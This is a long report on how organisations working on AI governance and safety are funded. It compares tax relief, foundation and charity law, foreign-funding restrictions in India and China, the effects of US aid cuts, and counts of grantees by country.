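The American figures leave out state taxes and a new rule that lets donors who itemise deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5% of their income. The middle-income American is in the 22% band and takes the standard deduction. Until 2026 such a donor got no relief and paid the full $100, but they can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts a year, or $2,000 for a couple. The middle-income German has a marginal tax rate of 30%. France cuts a donor's tax bill by 66% of the gift, whatever their tax rate, for gifts of up to 20% of taxable income.

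Founders and early employees usually give shares, which are even cheaper to give than cash. If an American sold shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $100, they would keep about $76 after federal capital gains tax. Giving the shares away saves $35 of income tax, so the gift costs about $41. A British donor with similar listed shares worth £100 would keep £76 after selling and would save £45 by giving, so the gift costs £31.

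For these gifts, France offers more generous tax relief than the United States, although Wang wrote in 2006 that no industrial country offered more generous tax incentives for giving. After tax relief, a French donor pays about half as much as an American in the top tax bracket for the same gift, yet the French give a far smaller share of their national income. Tax relief probably affects how much people give within a country, but it can't explain most of the gap between countries.

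The overall level of tax may explain more of the difference. Among rich countries in the Johns Hopkins data, private giving was lower where the public sector was larger. People who pay high taxes may feel that they have already contributed, and they have less left to give. But the same pattern would appear if countries with strong labour movements came to prefer public provision to charity, so the correlation doesn't prove that high taxes reduce giving.

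### Foundation law and payout rules

American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Britain, Germany and Switzerland have no equivalent rule. German law instead expects a charitable foundation to preserve its capital and to spend most of its income within about two years.

The difference is large when returns are low. A German foundation with €100 million in bonds that yield 2% could meet its legal duty by spending its income of €2 million. An American foundation of the same size would have to pay out about $5 million, drawing on its capital if necessary. The American rule matters more for old foundations such as Ford and MacArthur than for Good Ventures, which is trying to give its money away quickly.

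American law also stops most private foundations from controlling a large company. A foundation and its insiders together can usually own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. In Germany, the Robert Bosch Foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the engineering group, and funds its work from the dividends. It can't easily sell part of the company to pay for a sudden increase in grants, whereas an American foundation with a diversified portfolio can sell investments within weeks if its board agrees.

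### Giving across borders

Hein Persche, a German tax adviser, gave bed linen, walking frames and toy cars worth about €18,000 to a care home in Portugal in 2003. The German tax office refused him a deduction because the home wasn't in Germany. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't refuse tax relief for that reason alone and must let the donor prove that the foreign organisation meets the state's own rules for charities.

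The ruling gave donors a right that is hard to use. Tax authorities don't have to accept another country's list of charities, so the donor may need to supply the foreign group's statutes and accounts, sometimes in translation. Few people would do this for a gift of €200 to a digital rights group in Warsaw. Donors can avoid this paperwork by giving through Transnational Giving Europe, a network of foundations. A member foundation in the donor's country checks the foreign group and passes the money on, normally for a fee.

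Giving across borders is harder outside the EU. Britain stopped giving tax relief on gifts to EU charities after Brexit, with the last exceptions ending in 2024. Americans generally can't deduct gifts made directly to foreign organisations. American foundations can fund a foreign organisation, but they must either establish that it is equivalent to an American charity or monitor how it spends the grant. Foundations with lawyers can afford the legal work, but most individuals can't. The rules therefore push European groups seeking money abroad towards a few large foundations.

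### How much politics a charity may do

Most American charities can choose a spending test that sets a strict but easily calculated limit on lobbying. The limit rises more slowly as a charity's spending grows, and stops at $1 million once the charity spends about $17 million a year. An organisation with a budget of $50 million could therefore spend only 2% of it on lobbying.

England and Wales don't limit how much a charity can spend on campaigning that supports its purposes. But under guidance from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities there, a charity can't have a political purpose or make political activity its only continuing activity. So a research institute that lobbies for AI regulation is fairly safe from losing its charitable status, but a group that exists only to get one AI bill through Parliament would probably not qualify as a charity.

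German law is the hardest to predict. In 2014 a Frankfurt tax office withdrew public-benefit status from Attac, a network that campaigns on issues such as a financial transaction tax. Attac won in a lower court, but the Federal Fiscal Court overturned that decision in January 2019. It held that trying to shape public opinion and political decisions isn't a charitable purpose in itself, and that an organisation may do so only in support of a purpose listed in the tax code. Political education is listed, but the court said it must be open-minded and can't consist of pressing the organisation's own demands.

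When Attac lost its charitable status, its donors lost their tax relief, and many foundations can't fund an organisation without that status. Campact, an online campaign group, lost its status in 2019. The finance ministry has since told tax offices to tolerate occasional political statements on subjects outside an organisation's charitable purposes, but human rights as such still isn't on the list of those purposes. A German group working on facial recognition must therefore fit its campaign under a listed purpose, such as consumer protection or education. It can often do this, but the risk of losing its status years later gives cautious boards a reason to choose research over campaigning.

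### Germany, Spain and Poland

Civil society groups working on AI have better access to philanthropic money in Germany than in most of Europe. In the 2023 survey by the European AI & Society Fund, grantees working in Spain and Poland said that many foundations didn't cover their countries. They also found it hard to become known abroad, because they published mostly in Spanish or Polish.

In the survey's companion interviews, five of the 11 foundations that Julia Reinhardt interviewed were German, and none was Spanish or Polish. This suggests where willing funders are, but the exact numbers mean little because the fund wasn't trying to draw a representative sample. The fund also found that many European foundations support democracy, and that some were beginning to fund work on technology for that reason. It links their support for democracy to the experience of Nazism and the Second World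 War. It didn't compare countries on this point, but it cites Germany's Schöpflin Foundation as one example of a funder that describes its work in terms of democracy.

Spain's difficulty lies partly in how foundations spend their money. The "la Caixa" Foundation, which owns a large stake in CaixaBank, has a budget of more than €600 million a year. It spends much of this on its own programmes, research and social services, so little is open to a group that wants to challenge a ministry's welfare algorithm. In 1995 philanthropy supplied a much larger share of non-profit income in Spain than in Germany, so national averages are a poor guide to an AI group's funding position.

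Polish foundations had to start almost from nothing after 1989, and foreign donors paid for much of the country's early civil society. Poles can now direct 1.5% of their income tax to a public-benefit organisation at no cost to themselves. The scheme works best for causes that people find moving, such as the treatment of sick children, which receives a large part of the money. This puts organisations that work on technical subjects, such as the analysis of credit-scoring software, at a disadvantage.

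Pooled funds can partly make up for such gaps. One of them, the European AI & Society Fund, has supported organisations in 27 countries. Funding in France may also improve. In 2023, Fondation de France, which hosts more than 900 smaller foundations, planned to make digital change one of three themes in its five-year strategy, and had found about 23 members already working on the subject or something close to it. It has since become a partner of the European fund.

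### How far do European groups depend on American money?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of European groups' funding comes from the United States. The Johns Hopkins project left out foreign money, and few European groups publish enough detail to calculate the share. Known grants show that American money reaches every part of the field, including groups that look entirely European.

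Open Society's retreat from the EU showed how much rights groups had relied on one American foundation. The European AI & Society Fund has eight partners with American money. One of them, Luminate, gave the fund $1 million (*Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*). That equals more than a third of what the fund distributed in 2025.

American money has helped pay for research on European policy and for training people who may later write it. Open Philanthropy, a US funder, gave €390,528 to the Berlin think tank interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, for reports on where AI talent moves and how the microchip supply chain works (Open Philanthropy, *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung*, 2022). The grant equalled about a fifth of interface's 2024 income, although it may have covered more than one year. Open Philanthropy also gave $461,069 to Training for Good, partly for a fellowship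 that prepares people for careers in EU technology policy.

A funder's address is a poor guide to where its donors made their money. Founders Pledge, which started in London, gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups. Entrepreneurs from many countries give through Founders Pledge, so the grant could be British, German or American money.

This dependence is probably greatest for work on catastrophic risks, because until recently hardly any large European donor except Tallinn paid for it. Rights groups can at least turn to European foundations such as Bosch, Mercator and Adessium, even if the grants are small.

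### Astralis and the GTR fund

Astralis is one of two newer funders that could reduce the dependence on American donors. It runs a pooled fund called Shared Horizons and has staff in Britain, Sweden and the United States. According to a job advertisement that Manifund found, it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, on just over 15 grantees. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year, which can include pledges as well as payments. It aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027.

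Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. This avoids the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it also rules out gifts from Anthropic's current staff, perhaps the largest new source of money in the field. Its donors come from several countries, and some may be American. It funds work in Asia, including China, as well as in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank.

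On 14 September 2026 Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years. That is about €17 million a year over three years, or €7 million a year over seven. Even the lower figure is about three times what the European AI & Society Fund distributed in 2025. Beckers set up the foundation behind the fund in 2023 with his sister Lisa, who manages it.

The GTR fund is unusually open. Anyone can apply at any time with a CV and a one- to three-page proposal, and the fund aims to give a first answer within 21 days. Astralis normally takes no unsolicited requests. GTR prefers to back individuals and very young organisations. It has no geographic focus, so a researcher in Madrid or Warsaw can apply on the same terms as one in Berlin. Its earlier grantees include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports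 insiders who report dangerous practices.

It is still the commitment of one man, Beckers, and its listed team has four people. He made his money investing in technology companies, so a crash in AI shares could hurt him at the same time as Moskovitz and Anthropic's founders. He also appears on Astralis's homepage, so the two funders may be less independent of each other than they look.

Both funders concentrate on the dangers of advanced AI. GTR's list of topics includes the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on social behaviour, and a rights group could argue that its work fits either. But little else on the list would fit a Spanish group that helps delivery couriers or a Polish one that challenges credit scoring, and such groups would still have to seek money mainly from the older foundations.

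## How are organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America funded?

Groups working on AI governance in Africa and Latin America rely mostly on foreign money, usually for short projects funded by foundations and aid agencies. The largest of those agencies, USAID, closed in 2025. In the richer parts of Asia, governments, members and companies pay for more of the work. India and China make it hard for groups to accept foreign money.

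### Who pays for nine organisations

Aid often passes through several organisations before it reaches a local group. An aid agency signs a large contract with an international organisation, which hires a national group for part of the project. The national group may then pay smaller groups. Agencies like this arrangement because a big contractor can meet their audit and reporting rules. USAID gave 12% of its money directly to local partners, according to The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026). The last group in the chain typically gets a year or two of work designed by another organisation.

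| Organisation | Work | Known sources of money | Fits the usual pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPESA, Uganda | Research and advocacy on technology policy | British aid at its start, then foreign foundations and agencies | Yes |
| KICTANet, Kenya | Policy network | Projects from foreign donors, including British aid | Yes |
| Paradigm Initiative, Nigeria | Digital rights | Ford, Luminate and other foreign donors | Yes |
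| Derechos Digitales, Chile | Digital rights | Ford; Canadian aid for research on AI | Yes |
| InternetLab, Brazil | Research on law and technology | Ford and other foundations, Google | Mostly |
| Internet Freedom Foundation, India | Digital rights | Indian individuals and some companies | No |
| AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Tools for testing AI | The government agency that set it up, and large companies | No |
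| People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, South Korea | Campaigns, including on the country's AI law | Members and small donors | No |
| Concordia AI, China | AI safety and governance | Advisory work | No |

Lists of supporters seldom give amounts, so the table can't show how much each organisation depends on its largest donor. The five African and Latin American organisations have similar funders, and Ford supports at least three of them.

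Small donors could hardly replace foreign grants in the poorest countries. The roughly €100 a year that a member of noyb pays is around a tenth of average annual income per person in Uganda. Foreign grants also protect a group when its country's currency collapses. The Nigerian naira lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar in 2023 and 2024, so a dollar grant bought much more in Nigeria while donations in naira lost value.

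Catastrophic-risk groups in these regions also look abroad. Astralis, for example, funds work in Singapore and China.

### Money for using AI and money for governing it

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that annual funding for AI in development is about $350–600 million and that roughly a dozen institutions supply most of it. They give no source or method, but they have worked for several of these funders, so the figure is probably an informed guess. They also want funders to require independent audits, which their own organisation, Eticas, sells.

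Gastón Wright, writing in Alliance Magazine, cites $9–11 billion from the EU, the World Bank and similar institutions for digital governance, AI and "digital transformation". This is at least 15 times the other estimate, presumably because it includes spending on things like digital identity systems and online tax offices.

Most of the projects that funders announce put AI to use or help people build it:

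| Funder or initiative | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60bn | Proposed, April 2025 | Research, start-ups, infrastructure and governance |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200m | Announced, May 2026 | Health, education and economic mobility |
| AI4D Funders Collaborative | Over $100m | Committed, no period given | Data and computing, skills, applications, governance |
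| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $73.5m | Committed, 2024 | "AI for humanity", at 144 organisations |
| Google, in Africa | $37m | Announced, 2025 | Support for AI development |
| Gates and three governments | $10m | Committed | African languages in AI models |
| Gates and Rwanda | $7.5m | Pledged, 2025 | AI in health, farming and education |

The African, Google and Rwandan figures come from *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026). The information on the languages grant comes from Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*.

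Adding up the table would be a mistake. The Africa AI Fund alone is a hundred times the top of the yearly estimate, and African leaders have only proposed it. Part of the Anthropic and Gates sum consists of credits for using Anthropic's models. Velasco and colleagues also list Microsoft's spending on data centres, which is ordinary business investment. (They give it as $14.7 billion in Brazil, but Microsoft announced that figure in reais, worth about $2.7 billion.)

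Their own plan for financing AI in poorer countries shows how governance gets left out of budgets. They call governance an essential "enabler" but build the plan around computing power, data and algorithms.

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) has probably done the most to fund governance research. In 2020 it started an African programme, AI4D, with Sweden's aid agency. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain, Canada and other partners announced an £80 million successor. IDRC has long supported Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, and paid for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' policies and was led by African researchers.

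The AI4D Funders Collaborative coordinates IDRC, the British, German, Japanese and Swedish aid authorities, the Gates Foundation and Community Jameel, a philanthropy founded by a Saudi family. Governance is one of the collaborative's four areas, so an equal split of the $100 million would give it $25 million. The members haven't said how they divide the money or how many years it covers.

Governments in these regions spend even smaller shares on oversight. Brazil's plan allots less than 0.5% to it, and India's national AI mission set aside about ₹205 million of its ₹104 billion, or 0.2%, for "safe and trusted AI". If foreign funders gave governance 5% of the $350–600 million, at least ten times the share in either country, that would be $17.5–30 million a year for three continents, roughly the size of Coefficient's largest grant to Epoch AI.

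However, a count of AI grants would miss some of the most effective work. In Argentina, the human rights group CELS and a smaller partner, ODIA, challenged Buenos Aires' facial recognition system in court. The law allowed the system to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered examinations found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on it. A judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. Ford has funded CELS for decades, mostly for work unrelated to AI. Flexible grants from Ford or Luminate can pay for such a case as soon as it comes up, whereas a two-year grant for a crop-forecasting project can't.

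### What the American aid cuts did

The US government had for decades been the world's largest donor to human rights work, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026). The closest figure for digital rights comes from Internews' *Crisis in Journalism* (2025). Congress approved $271.5 million for independent media and the free flow of information in the 2024 financial year, of which about $150 million supported journalism directly. The other $121.5 million covered freedom of expression, technology policy, digital rights and related subjects, and AI can only have been a small part of it.

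In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, including payment for work that groups had already done. By March it had ended about 86% of USAID's awards and 41% of the State Department's. Democracy, rights and peacebuilding programmes lost more than 1,600 grants worth over $14 billion, almost 70% of the total, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Officials never published a complete list and kept revising the one they sent to Congress, so these totals are approximate.

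By April 2025, 71% of the digital rights groups in poorer countries surveyed by the Tech Global Institute had scaled back their programmes (Jahangir, 2025, *100 Days of Trump*). CIPESA found that 92% of affected African groups had reduced their activities and nearly 35% had laid off staff.

These percentages probably overstate the damage across the field. The Tech Global Institute recruited respondents through an open call, and a group that had just lost half its budget had more reason to answer than one that had lost nothing. Kidiavai told readers of a Kenyan mailing list, in the invitation *Survey Assessing the Impact of U.S. Funding Cuts on Global South Organizations*, that the results would support advocacy with donors.

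Megatrends Afrika's *Debating Trump 2.0 and Implications for Africa* points out that surveys of civil society in general have similar weaknesses. The largest African survey covered over 500 organisations in 42 countries, according to Firelight Foundation's *Groundbreaking survey finds how deep funding cuts affected African CSOs*. Of the organisations with US government funding, 38.3% lost more than half of their planned 2025 budget (Africa Solutions Media Hub, *From Fragility to Fortitude report by EPIC-Africa and @AfricanNGOs*, 2025).

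Individual cases are better evidence. Freedom House, an American non-profit, lost the grant that paid half the yearly cost of *Freedom on the Net*, its global survey of internet freedom. Partners of EngageMedia, an Asian digital rights group, had to cut their work in Bangladesh and Cambodia almost immediately. The successor to Greater Internet Freedom, a programme that Jahangir's interviewee called probably the largest of its kind, shut down.

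Little of this was AI work, but the groups that lost staff are often the only ones in their country able to review and respond to an AI bill. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA said the cuts were making it harder for African groups to take part in lawmaking.

Other donors have replaced only a little of the money. CIPESA's Africa Digital Rights Fund gave eleven groups a total of $140,000, or about $12,700 each, which is enough for a short project (Kalemera, *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits*). *Freedom on the Net* survived with money from the Dutch foreign ministry, a Dutch lottery, Google and others (Freedom House, *Freedom on the Net 2025*, 2025), but few groups in Kampala or Dhaka have contacts with donors like these.

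Some American money may return. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully ended the grant to the Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, and must pay the fund $43.5 million (Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026)). But the State Department's priorities have changed. Officials want to spend human rights aid on advocacy for white South Africans and right-wing causes in Europe, according to ProPublica's *Trump Officials Want To Use Human Rights Aid* (2026).

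European governments are also cutting aid. Britain, a major funder of AI4D, is reducing its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The OECD projected that aid for government and civil society would fall by 21–36% between 2023 and 2025.

### The CIVICUS survey

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, surveyed its members about AI and received 293 replies. About 50 organisations, or 17% of respondents, said they try to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third said they would like to, and nearly half said they do no such work.

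CIVICUS surveyed only its own members, so the 17% doesn't describe civil society as a whole. It doesn't say how many members received the questionnaire. Those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true share among members is probably lower. The figure also includes members in rich countries, so it can't show how much less advocacy happens in Africa than in Europe.

Survey respondents said a lack of money and skilled staff held them back. CIVICUS treats these as one problem, because a group without money can't hire anyone who understands AI. A Ugandan organisation said it couldn't afford to attend the forums where officials discuss regulation. A Nigerian respondent couldn't find local experts to check facial recognition systems for bias. Forus' *AI and Civil Society* (2025) reports the same shortage of funds and research capacity. It mentions an EU-funded consortium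 of nine organisations that helps groups take part in internet governance. This is useful, but it is again project money.

Other obstacles would remain even if funding improved. Some 45% of respondents said that those using AI systems don't reveal when and how they use them, and 38% complained that developers keep secret how the systems work. Groups also feared that governments would retaliate or cancel their registration. An organisation in Afghanistan said it does no AI advocacy because of security concerns and restrictions on its work. Visa requirements, travel costs and the use of English keep many others out of international meetings.

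Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that Indian and foreign funders pay generously for work on AI safety or on guardrails agreed with government. She said of research into whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all, "There is no money for that research." This is one person's experience, but India's rules on foreign funding make it plausible.

### India's licence for foreign money

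India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) makes a group get the government's permission before it takes a foreign grant. Parliament tightened the law in 2020. It now works like this:

1. **Registration.** The group applies to the Ministry of Home Affairs. It must normally have existed for three years and spent at least ₹1.5 million (about $17,000) on its main work in that time. A newer group can ask for permission to accept one specific grant.
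2. **Receiving money.** All foreign money must first arrive in an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi.
3. **Spending.** The group may spend at most 20% on administration. It may not pass any of the money to another organisation.
4. **Reporting and renewal.** It files accounts every year and must renew its registration every five years.
5. **Suspension and cancellation.** The ministry can suspend a registration for 180 days and then for another 180. During that time the group can't receive foreign money, and needs permission to spend even a quarter of what it has left. After a cancellation it can't register again for three years.

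The law bars political parties, news organisations and "organisations of a political nature" from foreign money altogether.

Suppose a British foundation has £200,000 for a study of how Indian police use facial recognition. It wants a Delhi institute to lead the study and pay four local groups £30,000 each. The institute can't pass the money on, so the foundation has to make five separate grants. If two of the local groups have no registration, £60,000 can't be spent as planned. The institute can spend up to £16,000 of its own £80,000 on rent, accounts and management. Researchers' salaries don't count towards that limit, so the ban on passing money on does more harm than the cap. The ban rules out pooled funds and regranting with foreign money inside India, and small groups elsewhere often get their first grant in these ways.

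The Centre for Policy Research (CPR), a Delhi think tank founded in 1973, worked on subjects such as welfare, cities and air pollution. About three-quarters of its money came from abroad, including from the Gates Foundation. Tax officials inspected its offices in September 2022, and the ministry suspended its registration in February 2023. By the time the ministry cancelled the registration in January 2024, CPR had lost most of its staff. The ministry alleged, among other things, that CPR had used foreign money to publish current affairs programmes. CPR replied that these were policy reports on its own website, and called the decision incomprehensible and disproportionate.

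Almost all think tanks publish policy reports on their websites. If these reports can count as current affairs, an institute with foreign funding takes a risk each time it comments on an AI bill. CPR was also unusually well connected, with former senior officials on its board, and a three-year-old AI institute would have much less protection. The ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 registrations since 2011, though many belonged to groups that had stopped filing accounts.

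Indian groups can work around the law on foreign contributions by raising money at home, as the Internet Freedom Foundation does. They can also sell services to foreign clients, because an ordinary commercial fee doesn't count as a foreign contribution.

Indian companies are another possible source of funding, since large ones must spend 2% of their profits on social causes. They tend to choose education and health, and few would want to annoy the government by funding its critics. Rich individuals have been more willing to fund the development of AI than scrutiny of it. In 2022, for example, Rohini Nilekani and Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys, gave ₹360 million for AI4Bharat, a university centre that makes language technology for Indian languages.

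Similar laws are spreading. In 2021, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, dropped a bill to tax foreign grants after protests from abroad, but in May 2025 his party passed a version with a 30% tax. Peru also passed a law in 2025 that stops groups from using foreign aid to sue the state, which would make a case like the one in Buenos Aires very hard to fund. The Global Democracy Coalition argues that governments became bolder as American pressure weakened, which fits the timing in El Salvador.

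Organisations in Egypt need government approval to receive foreign money, but they still relied on it heavily. Cuts in American aid cost organisations there 60–100% of their budgets, according to ReliefWeb. Governments can also silence digital rights groups without restricting their funding, for example by prosecuting critics under cybercrime laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### China's law on overseas NGOs

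India regulates the groups that receive foreign money, whereas China mainly regulates the foreign organisations that give it, under a law in force since January 2017. A foreign foundation that wants to fund work in mainland China has two choices.

A foreign organisation can open a representative office in China, but it must first find a Chinese state body willing to supervise it and then register with the police. The office submits its plans before each year and audited accounts afterwards. Finding a supervisor is usually the hardest part, because few state bodies want to answer for a foreign organisation that works on a sensitive subject.

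An overseas foundation can instead run a temporary activity for up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a university or an officially registered association. The partner must get official approval, report the activity to the police at least 15 days before it starts, and receive the money through its own bank account. A foundation that uses neither route can't legally fund activities in mainland China. The law also forbids all overseas NGOs from funding political activities.

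This favours universities and conferences. A foreign foundation could plausibly pay for a Beijing university to hold a workshop on testing AI models, but it couldn't fund a Chinese group to campaign against police cameras.

Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded in Beijing, is a social enterprise rather than a charity, and it earns money from advisory work (its earlier English name was Concordia Consulting). It reports on AI safety in China for foreign readers, and in 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. Unlike most Chinese non-profits, it doesn't need a state body to sponsor it, because it is a company. It also doesn't have to name its clients or disclose what they pay, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from abroad.

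Most Chinese research on AI governance is done at state universities and laboratories or at technology companies. In February 2025 several of these institutions, including Tsinghua University, formed a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Government money for AI safety in China therefore goes to bodies the state already oversees.

### Singapore, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf

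Singapore's government pays for much of the country's work on AI safety. Its AI Safety Institute focuses partly on testing models in several languages and is part of the Digital Trust Centre, which started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money (Sengupta, 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*). The AI Verify Foundation, whose leading members include Google and Microsoft, gives companies free tools for testing their systems.

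Independent critics in Singapore find it harder to raise money. The government has designated two human rights groups, Maruah and the Think Centre, as political associations, so they can't accept foreign donations. A foreign funder can more safely support a research group such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, in South Korea, is the best evidence in these regions that members can fund criticism of the state. It began in 1994, relies on members' dues and donations, and takes no government money. It was among the groups that criticised the country's AI law for giving people too little protection from harmful systems. But AI is only one of its many subjects, so its members wouldn't necessarily pay for a group that worked only on AI.

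Japan's government and large foundations fund work on AI, but little of their money seems to reach campaigners. The country's AI Safety Institute is part of a government technology agency. The Toyota Foundation has funded research, mainly at universities, on how advanced technologies such as AI affect society.

The Gulf states are more important as donors than as places for civil society organisations to work. In 2025, a programme led by the United Arab Emirates sent AI forecasts of the monsoon by text message to 38 million Indian farmers, with plans to expand to 11 countries in 2026, according to The National. At home, the Emirates has built a university devoted to AI, and Saudi Arabia hosts a centre for AI ethics under UNESCO's auspices. Neither country allows independent human rights groups to work openly, so a local organisation couldn't investigate how the police use AI even if a foreign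 foundation offered to fund it.

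## Are the organisations found where the money is?

A common claim is that civil society organisations cluster in the countries where the most money is available to them. If this holds for AI governance, a country with twice as much accessible funding as a similar country should have noticeably more organisations. Much foundation wealth is not accessible for this work. Swiss foundations hold about three times as much per resident as American ones, but a Geneva think tank working on AI governance can't get a grant from a foundation that funds only hospitals. If organisations and money do cluster together, the reason could be that money attracts organisations, that organisations attract money, or that AI companies and governments attract both.

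### Resource mobilisation theory

The claim usually rests on resource mobilisation theory, which sociologists developed in the 1970s. Earlier theories explained protest movements mainly by grievances. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) assumed instead that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that money, labour and organisation determine which discontents produce one. One of their examples is Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Older Americans formed groups to lobby for it only after the bill had reached Congress, and a body created by the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, organised the groups.

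Three of their hypotheses bear on AI governance:

1. As people and institutions have more money and time to spare, social movements receive more of both.
2. The more resources movements can draw on, the more new organisations appear to compete for them.
3. New organisations become more likely as sympathisers who would not benefit themselves grow richer, even if the people who would benefit stay poor.

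The third hypothesis fits many rights groups well. For example, foundations pay for a campaign that Spanish delivery couriers could hardly finance themselves. It fits catastrophic-risk groups less well, because donors who fear human extinction expect to benefit from preventing it.

McCarthy and Zald wrote about growth over time in one country, the United States, and mostly about groups on the left. They called their first hypothesis more of an "orienting postulate" than something researchers could test directly. They also said that political freedom and repression change what a given sum can achieve, which is true of India and China. Their theory therefore gives a reason to expect organisations where the money is, but they did not test whether it explains differences between countries.

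### What the maps count

No public map gives a reliable number of AI governance organisations in each country. The Stanford database by Bernholz and Blake at least counts organisations. They searched organisations' websites, funders' websites and news articles, and recorded their rules for handling non-English sites, China and Russia. They send the spreadsheet to anyone who asks but publish no totals by country. Searching funders' websites also makes groups with grants easier to find than groups without them, so the database will tend to show organisations where the money is.

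Directories of AI safety groups have other gaps. *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories by type of work, with no category for country. Volunteers and community members maintain the lists on the same website, according to *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety*, so groups they know are more likely to appear. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* labels entries by country and counts 117 organisations in 16 countries. But the entries include companies, government agencies and an intergovernmental standard, and Redwood Research appears twice, so national shares calculated from this list would mean little.

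Even a careful compiler starts from a particular circle of contacts. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) comes from an attempt, over several weeks that spring, to list every organisation in the field for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. Its compiler had never heard of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with 34 employees, before starting. The search found it, but a three-person group in Bogotá that publishes in Spanish would be much easier to miss.

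Funders have contacts of their own. The Packard Foundation's *AI x Democracy* (2026) draws on interviews with 40 people, including funders, researchers and campaigners, and its appendix describes more than 130 organisations. The appendix is a good guide to organisations that American funders could approach, but it represents organisations worldwide poorly.

*Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, has the widest geographical coverage. It counted 734 AI policy initiatives, such as laws, national strategies and published principles, from 78 countries and regional organisations. Civil society led only 51 of them, of which 38 were in the Global North, five in the Global South and eight in neither. This count would miss, for example, a group that sues the police but never publishes guidelines.

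In the institute's data, civil society led 7% of initiatives in the North and 3% in the South. But the institute's main source, an OECD database, leaves civil society out, and it supplied 48% of the Northern entries and 58% of the Southern ones. Without those entries, the shares rise to about 14% and 7% (some initiatives came from several sources, so exact figures aren't possible). About seven more Southern initiatives led by civil society would close the remaining gap. The institute also searched the web for missing entries, but the search phrases it gives are all in English, so it could have missed that many documents in other languages.

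### Counting from grant lists

A complete grantee list avoids some of these problems, though it covers only the groups that one funder chose. The Ford Foundation named all 12 organisations in Humanity AI's first pooled round of grants, counting the Digital Public Library of America, a partner in the AI Civics project. All 12 are headquartered in the United States.

Four of Humanity AI's ten member foundations have their headquarters in New York, as do four of the grantees: AI Now, Data & Society, the Council on Foreign Relations and Kinfolk Tech. Another four members and at least two grantees are in the San Francisco area. No member is in Washington, but three grantees are (the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Pulitzer Center and Student Defense). The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that groups settle near lawmakers as well as funders.

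The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a larger sample, with 88 recommendations worth $34.3 million. The fund's list has no column for country, so counting them by country takes two steps.

The first step is to assign each recommendation to the country of the charity that receives the money. Some charities' names include a legal form that indicates the country, such as "z.s." for a Czech association, "e.V." for a German one and "Stichting" for a Dutch foundation. Known addresses identify the country for most of the others.

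The second step corrects for foreign groups' American branches and for fiscal sponsors, which are charities that accept grants for projects without charitable status. For example, the ILINA Program works in Nairobi but receives its money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California. In the second column below, eight such recommendations are counted in the country where the group is based instead of in the United States, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub's is counted in Singapore instead of Britain.

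| Country | By receiving charity | By where the group is based |
|---|---|---|
| United States, or unclear | 71 ($30.95m) | 63 ($26.46m) |
| United Kingdom | 7 ($1.19m) | 10 ($3.01m) |
| Switzerland | 1 ($0.40m) | 2 ($1.90m) |
| Czech Republic | 4 ($0.95m) | 4 ($0.95m) |
| Netherlands | 1 ($0.10m) | 2 ($0.43m) |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 ($0.37m) |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 ($0.34m) |
| France | 1 ($0.31m) | 1 ($0.31m) |
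| Germany | 1 ($0.25m) | 1 ($0.25m) |
| Israel | 1 ($0.08m) | 2 ($0.22m) |
| Canada | 1 ($0.10m) | 1 ($0.10m) |

The American share falls from 90% to 77% of the money, and Britain's more than doubles. Counting only by receiving charity would overstate the American share of the field. Even 77% is probably too high, because the first row includes groups with no clear home, such as AI Safety Camp, whose members work online. Most of the Swiss total is a single sum of $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity.

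Jaan Tallinn, who funded the whole round, is Estonian, but none of the 88 recommendations went to a group with an obvious base in Estonia. At least six of the nine evaluators SFF named work in the United States. For this fund, the evaluators' contacts seem to matter more than the donor's home country.

### Calls that exclude other countries

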